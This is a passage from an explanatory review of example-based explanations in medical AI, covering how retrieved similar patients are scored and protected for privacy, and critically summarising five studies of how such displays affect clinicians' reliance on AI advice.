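The confidence is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 0 or 1. Since p depends on the neighbours' relative distances, moving every neighbour ten times farther away would not change the confidence. Seven very poor matches with the same diagnosis would still give a confidence of 1.

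The score can also miss errors when most of the neighbours have a different diagnosis from the patient. *CogCBR* gave one healthy person a 90 percent probability of Parkinson's disease, with a confidence of 0.53, because six of the seven neighbours had the disease. Its developers say the system would have caught this error, because a confidence threshold of 0.6 would send the person to a specialist. But only 13.9 percent of predictions reached that threshold, so specialists would have to review the other 86.1 percent. A threshold of 0.1, which kept 68.7 percent of predictions, would have missed the error.

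The recording contained a better clue. The person walked at a normal speed, but the sensors recorded no time with both feet on the ground, which suggests a fault. A clinician who saw the query patient's measurements beside those of the neighbours could have noticed this.

### Protecting the patients who are shown

A retriever needs the training records for as long as it is in use, whereas a network can still make predictions after its developers delete them. Dodge notes that someone must also have permission to show the records. Storing and showing them can spread patient data more widely than a prediction alone would. For example, *CogCBR*'s developers suggest running it on wearable devices, and the 8.4-kilobyte package installed on each device would include the stored patients' measurements and diagnoses.

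Patients can still be identified after their names are removed. Dodge warns that a combination of details such as sex, race, birth date and location can identify someone indirectly. The age, sex, recording site and date that help a clinician judge a *CogCBR* match could also identify the patient. Researchers have even re-identified people from chest X-rays and brain scans, according to Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*.

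*Restricted access* preserves the most evidence. Only staff already allowed to read the records can see the retrieved patients, and they can check the notes, treatment and later outcomes. However, the doctor may not be able to show these cases to the patient being treated. Hospitals that cannot share records also have fewer cases to search, so they are less likely to find a close match for a patient with a rare disease. The diagnostic system in Okayama avoids much of this problem by retrieving published cases, though these may not represent the clinic's own patients.

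*Aggregation* replaces individual records with totals, such as "8 of 12 similar patients needed intensive care". The clinician can no longer check whether one of the 12 had a wrong diagnosis or an unusual reason for the outcome. Small totals can still identify people, so a hospital may have to hide the total for any group below a minimum size. This rule again affects patients with rare diseases most.

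*Synthetic stand-ins* are artificial images that replace real ones and show the same disease. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires such an image to be understandable, protect privacy and preserve the evidence that made the original useful. Montenegro and Cardoso try to meet these requirements with a network that converts an image into three lists of numbers, one for identity, one for medical features and one for everything else. During training, the network swaps one list between two patients and learns to keep the other two unchanged. A second network then generates an artificial identity unlike those in the training data, and a decoder builds a new image from it.

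They tested this on chest X-rays, looking for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

| Chest X-rays | Recognised as the original patient | Effusion correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 77% | 82% |
| Earlier method | 30% | 74% |
| New method | 11% | 78% |

The new method protected privacy better than the earlier one and preserved more signs of the disease. But the 11 percent figure comes from the kind of recognition network that the method was trained to defeat, and someone using another technique might identify more patients. The 78 percent figure covers only one disease. The network was also trained to keep the rest of the image, but Montenegro and Cardoso did not test whether signs of other conditions survived. A radiologist therefore could not assume that the new image still showed, for example, a small tumour or a broken rib.

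The network lost some detail even when it rebuilt the original X-rays without changing the identity. The rebuilt images scored only 0.65 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. A synthetic image may also have a different hidden representation from the real patient's, and then it no longer shows what the prediction network treated as similar. Developers can check this by running the synthetic image through the prediction network and measuring its distance from the query again. The display should also label the image as synthetic, because the outcome beside it happened to a real patient whose scan looked different.

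## Measuring the effect on clinicians' decisions

Showing similar patients is useful if it helps clinicians make better decisions, or equally good ones faster. Tests of faithfulness cannot establish this, because a faithful explanation may still lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, and an unfaithful one may remind the doctor of a disease they had overlooked. Researchers therefore have to give clinicians cases to decide and record what they do.

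### What a study needs to measure

The most important comparison is between doctors who see the prediction with similar patients and doctors who see only the prediction. Suppose doctors diagnose 60 percent of patients correctly without help, and 75 percent when they see a prediction and three similar patients. If doctors who see only the prediction also reach 75 percent, showing the similar patients did not improve accuracy.

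A study also needs to include patients for whom the system is wrong. *Over-reliance* means following the system's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. A display that simply makes doctors more willing to agree will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. If the system is usually right, average accuracy will still rise, so researchers need to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

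Even then, measuring accuracy can miss some over-reliance. Suppose a patient has ringworm, the doctor first suspects psoriasis, and the system suggests eczema. If the doctor switches to eczema, they have followed wrong advice, but their accuracy hasn't changed because both diagnoses were wrong. To detect this, researchers must record how often the final diagnosis matches the system's wrong one.

For numerical predictions, researchers can measure how far the advice moved the clinician's estimate. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, use a measure called the *weight of advice*:

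weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates that a pregnancy has lasted 200 days, the model estimates 210 and the sonographer settles on 206, the sonographer has moved 6 of the 10 days towards the model's estimate. The weight of advice is therefore 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. Whether this reliance was appropriate depends on whether the model's estimate or the sonographer's first estimate was closer to the truth. If the true figure was 198 days, the model's estimate was further off, and Nicolson and colleagues count this as over-reliance.

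Reliance, which is behaviour, is measured separately from trust, which is an attitude. Clinicians may say they distrust a system and still follow its advice, so a questionnaire can't replace a record of their decisions. Confidence and time also need their own measures, because an explanation can make clinicians more confident or slower without making them more accurate.

### Similar images in the diagnosis of skin disease

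*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; since published in *Nature Medicine*) is the largest study to compare showing similar images with showing the prediction alone. It tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Each person saw a network's predictions in one of four forms: with only a confidence score, with similar images, with a heat map, or with a written explanation from a large language model.

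The similar-image display worked much like a twin system. The program compared the hidden representation of the patient's photograph with those of the training images and showed three close matches, two with the same skin tone as the patient and one with the opposite tone. All three had the diagnosis the network had predicted, so if the network mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the user saw only real melanomas.

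Half of the participants diagnosed each image before seeing the advice, then gave a final answer after seeing it. The other half saw the advice immediately and later reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Only the first group gave an unaided answer, so the changes in accuracy below can be measured only in that group, which had about 78 lay people and 19 physicians for each type of explanation.

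#### Lay people

The lay participants had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The network was right about ten of them. Without help, participants were right 69.7 percent of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Display | Advice right | Advice wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
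| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |

Compared with the prediction alone, similar images added 2.3 points when the advice was right and subtracted 2.4 points when it was wrong. The overall result was better only because the advice was right five times as often as it was wrong. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that similar images changed lay people's decisions. If they did, the images seem to have made people more willing to agree with the network without making them better at judging when to agree.

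The benefit also depends on the network's accuracy. If the effects in the table stayed the same, lay people who saw similar images would do worse than with no help once the network was wrong more than 39 percent of the time. In practice, people might notice so many errors and stop following the network's advice.

Three dermatologists had rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the advice was right, lay people's accuracy improved by about the same amount whether the dermatologists had rated the similar images as good or poor explanations (p = 0.39). This may be because people responded mainly to the diagnosis attached to the images and made little use of what the images showed.

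Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people avoided. Across all four displays, accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points, while accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which could be chance. The advice mostly helped people avoid mistaking harmless moles for cancer, which would spare some of them worry and a clinic visit but would not find more cancers.

#### Physicians

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time. The table shows the improvement in percentage points, adjusted for differences between the physicians.

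| Display | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |

The prediction helped greatly, but there is no sign that adding similar images improved on it. The 4.8-point disadvantage with similar images on the first diagnosis could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. This matches the order of the results for the first diagnosis, but the order could change in another sample because so few physicians saw each display.

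Splitting the results by whether the advice was right doesn't reveal a benefit either. When the advice was right, physicians who saw similar images improved by 4.8 points less than those who saw only the prediction, and when it was wrong, their result was 3.9 points better. These differences are too uncertain to show that similar images made physicians more cautious, though they fit that explanation.

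Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice, because it hardly changed their accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the physicians were right only 11.5 percent of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by the 17 percentage points seen among lay people. Their accuracy also would not have fallen if they had replaced their own wrong diagnoses with the network's wrong diagnoses.

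The study's other measure of reliance has a similar weakness. Participants counted as "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the network was right. But a physician who ignored the network and had an 11.5 percent chance of diagnosing each image correctly would misdiagnose both of two images 78 percent of the time. Many physicians could therefore be labelled deferential simply because the task was difficult.

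A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, because they did the same task as the physicians. After adjustment for other differences, the share of participants labeled deferential was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). This supports the idea that expertise protects against wrong advice, though physicians may also have been less likely to be labeled deferential because they knew more dermatology.

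#### The language-model explanations

The "double-edged sword" in the study's title refers mainly to the language model's written explanations. These raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Only these explanations made the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice significantly wider than it was with the prediction alone (p = 0.035). They improved physicians' first diagnosis the least, by 17.7 points, though not significantly less than the prediction alone did.

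Xu and colleagues suggest that systems for the public might use similar images instead of written explanations, because images encourage people to compare rather than just accept the advice. Their results only partly support this. When the advice was wrong, similar images did less harm than written explanations but slightly more than showing the prediction with no explanation, which did the least harm of the four options.

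### Typical examples beside a chest X-ray

An earlier study, *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024), tested a simpler display. When a network diagnosed a chest X-ray, the screen showed four images in which physicians had confirmed the same diagnosis. The program chose them as typical examples of the disease, not for their similarity to the current patient. The display was meant to remind physicians what the disease looks like so they could check whether the new X-ray matched.

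The study recruited 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays by choosing from a list of 14 options. They saw three of the X-rays with the examples, three with a heat map, three with the prediction alone and three without any help. The researchers chose the images so that the network was wrong on a third of them. The table shows how often the physicians were right.

| Display | Network right | Network wrong |
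|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | 69% | 27% |
| Heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Prediction alone | 64% | 27% |
| No help | 45% | 24% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that their method outperformed the others. When the advice was right, their method scored 69 percent and the prediction alone scored 64 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval around the 69 percent runs from 57 to 81 percent. Each display produced only about 138 such decisions. A study would need about 1,400 per display to reliably detect a true difference between 64 and 69 percent, even if every decision were independent of the others.

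The row without help shows that the network tended to be wrong about X-rays that physicians also found difficult. Physicians who saw no prediction were right about only 24 percent of the X-rays that the network got wrong. With typical examples, accuracy fell from 69 percent when the network was right to 27 percent when it was wrong, but this drop alone does not show severe over-reliance.

Solomon and colleagues suggest both that physicians trusted the network too much and that they relied on their own expertise when the network was wrong. The accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right because, as in the dermatology study, a physician who would have been wrong anyway could adopt the network's error without any effect on accuracy. The table does show that the examples made no noticeable difference to physicians' accuracy when the network was wrong.

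### Prototypes for estimating the age of a fetus

In a 2025 study, Nicolson and colleagues tested a prototype network that estimates gestational age from an ultrasound image. Its explanations are matching training images and heat maps, so a sonographer can see that a fetus resembles an earlier one of known age.

Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age in 65 images at each of three stages, first alone, then with the network's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and the explanation.

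| | Alone | With prediction | With explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the network | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The prediction reduced the average error by almost 8 days. The explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could be chance (p = 0.6). Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may also account for some of this change. Explanations did not significantly affect the time taken, which was 17.2 seconds per image with the prediction and 19.6 seconds with the explanation.

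Participants were slightly but reliably more confident when they saw the explanations, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. Their trust in the algorithm may have fallen. Average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.084). Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants lost trust because the explanations did not match how they judged age by eye.

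Individual participants varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the network 49 percent of the time before seeing explanations and 98 percent afterwards, while another went from 97 to 69 percent. Participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve their estimates more (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error). But age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not use these results to decide in advance which staff should see explanations.

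The network's average error was 9.4 days, much smaller than the clinicians' error even when they could see its estimates. With explanations, participants ignored a better estimate from the network about twice as often as they followed a worse one, so under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. The task may have contributed, because sonographers normally calculate fetal age from measurements and have no training in estimating it by eye.

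### Showing cases for both possible diagnoses

In all three studies so far, the examples supported the network's prediction. Another earlier study, *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), used a system that gives no prediction. The doctor chooses a diagnosis first, and the system then shows the two most similar past patients with that diagnosis and the most similar patient with the other diagnosis.

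The aim was to make doctors interpret the images themselves. Doctors who are given no advice cannot simply accept it, and regular practice may keep their skills from declining. The study tested this approach with 16 orthopaedists (ten specialists and six residents), who looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays and made 288 decisions in total.

| First diagnosis | Diagnosis after seeing the cases | Decisions |
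|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 222 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

Accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent, not a significant change (p = 0.53). The doctors changed their minds only 16 times. Eleven changes were for the better, but if good and bad changes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that a study would need about 6,000 decisions to confirm an effect of this size.

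Even if the improvement was real, seeing similar patients may not have caused it. Every doctor had a second chance to look at the X-ray, and some might have corrected themselves without seeing anything new. A group that looked at the X-ray again without seeing similar patients would have separated the two effects. The study also had no group that saw a prediction, so it can't show whether withholding the prediction is better than giving it.

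Examples show that similar past patients could both help and mislead doctors. For two fractures that were hard to diagnose, the system found patients with the same damage to the front upper corner of a vertebra. But for another fracture that is hard to see on an ordinary X-ray, the closest matches were patients without fractures. In another case, the patient had no fracture but the closest match did. A doctor may treat the closest match's diagnosis as a recommendation, so there is still a risk of wrong advice even if the network's prediction is hidden.

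Showing two supporting cases and one opposing case may also have favoured the doctor's first opinion, which could be one reason so few doctors changed their minds. When confidence changed, it went up about twice as often as it went down. A doctor whose first diagnosis was wrong would have seen two patients with that diagnosis and might have become more certain of it.

Six of the ten specialists became more accurate, but none of the six residents did, even though the residents rated the similar cases as more useful. The residents had less room to improve because they had started with higher accuracy, 83 percent compared with 76 percent, and had spent longer on the task. The result is another reason not to judge a display by how useful people say it is.

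### Using past cases to introduce a system

Looking at similar patients can also help clinicians learn about a system before they rely on it. In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024), a network assessed from video how well stroke survivors performed an exercise in which they raised a hand to the mouth. Therapists could explore the training examples nearest to a patient. For each example, they saw the stroke survivor's condition, how well the network had performed and how far human therapists had agreed.

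Unlike the others, this display shows both whether similar patients had the predicted result and whether the network was reliable for such patients. A therapist who finds that the network misjudged several very similar patients has a specific reason to doubt its next prediction.

Sixteen therapists assessed videos with and without this introduction. In both conditions they first decided alone, then saw the network's output with a chart of the three features that contributed most to it. The network was wrong about half of the videos. The table gives the therapists' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms.

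| | Features only: before → after advice | Past cases and features: before → after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 84 → 88 | 87 → 88 |
| Network wrong | 79 → 68 | 86 → 79 |
| All videos | 81 → 78 | 86 → 84 |

Wrong advice lowered performance by 7 points when therapists had seen past cases and by 11 points when they had not. Lee and colleagues interpret the smaller drop as less over-reliance. However, right advice also helped less when therapists had seen past cases, raising performance by 1 point instead of 4. Therapists may have become less willing to follow the network in general, without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

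The count of decisions is even weaker evidence. Therapists agreed with wrong outputs in 4.9 percent of decisions when they saw past cases and 5.6 percent when they didn't. With 16 therapists making eight assessments each, that difference is about one decision. The two conditions also started at different levels, 86 and 81, before therapists saw any advice.

Therapists took 45 seconds per assessment with past cases and 60 seconds without them. If this difference holds up in a larger study, showing past cases could save time, provided that exploring them doesn't take up the time saved. The study had no condition with the prediction alone, so its results show only what past cases added to a chart of features.

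### Why the results differ

The five studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute their results to the similar cases.

| Study | Clinicians | Share of advice that was wrong | Clinician decided first | What the cases supported | Prediction-only comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 153 | about 21% | half of them | the prediction | yes |
| Solomon and colleagues | 69 | about 33% | no | the prediction | yes |
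| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 | numerical estimates | yes | the prediction | yes |
| Cabitza and colleagues | 16 | no explicit advice | yes | both diagnoses | no |
| Lee and colleagues | 16 | 50% | yes | whatever the neighbours showed | no |

None of the three studies with a prediction-only comparison found that adding examples significantly improved clinicians' accuracy. The studies were too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm, but they suggest that most of the improvement in AI-assisted diagnosis comes from the prediction itself.

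Whether the system was right affected the results far more than the type of explanation did. The therapists working with the stroke system did worse with advice than without it, but half of that advice was wrong. A hospital can't apply an average from such a study to a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time. It would need to know the separate effects of right and wrong advice, and its own system's error rate. Those effects may also differ from the study's, because clinicians who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

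Expertise probably matters, but the evidence is inconsistent. In the dermatology study, physicians seemed to defer less to the network than medical students did. Zewe quotes Xu as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the advice against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. In the chest X-ray study, however, when the network was right and physicians saw typical examples, those with less than 11 years of experience did slightly better than those with more, at about 70 versus 65 percent. In the spine study, specialists improved but residents didn't. Measuring how well someone performs the particular task without help may be better than counting years of practice.

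These differences limit what the studies in earlier sections can show about clinicians. In those studies, lay people judged alcohol levels, everyday photographs and the risk of reoffending. A lay person who sees a similar case usually has little independent knowledge to check it against, so the size of an effect on lay people is weak evidence of its size among specialists. A clinician who faces an unfamiliar disease may still be at risk of the same effect, since they also have little to check the case against.

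Studies of lay people are more relevant when a doctor shows the similar cases to the patient. Like some participants in the reoffending study, a patient might question whether comparing them with past patients is fair, even if the doctor finds it reasonable.

Having clinicians decide before they see the model's advice should reduce over-reliance, because they have already committed to their own reading. It also lets researchers see which decisions the advice changed. But the direct evidence for a benefit is weak. In the dermatology study, final accuracy was almost the same whether participants decided before or after seeing the advice, among both lay people and physicians. When similar images were shown, the share of deferential participants was lower among those who decided first, by 9.8 percentage points for lay people (p = 0.067) and 9.0 for physicians (p = 0.41). Both differences are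 in the expected direction, but neither is conclusive.

The difference between showing cases that support one diagnosis and cases that support several may matter most to a designer, but none of these studies tested it. Images that all share the predicted diagnosis can't show that another disease looks just as similar. The spine study included an opposing case but also removed the prediction, so its results can't be compared directly with the others.

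A more useful trial would give every clinician the same predictions and vary only the past cases shown with each prediction. One group would see no cases, a second would see cases with the predicted diagnosis, and a third would see those cases plus the closest case with a different diagnosis. Adding that last case would be useful if it reduced clinicians' agreement with wrong predictions more than their agreement with right ones.

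Such a trial would also need a more realistic setting. The physicians in the dermatology study saw a photograph without the patient's history and could not examine the skin. All five studies used images or videos on a screen, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. In a clinic, a doctor can ask another question or order a test when a similar case raises a doubt. That could make similar cases more useful than they were in these experiments, but a busy doctor might have less time to look at them.
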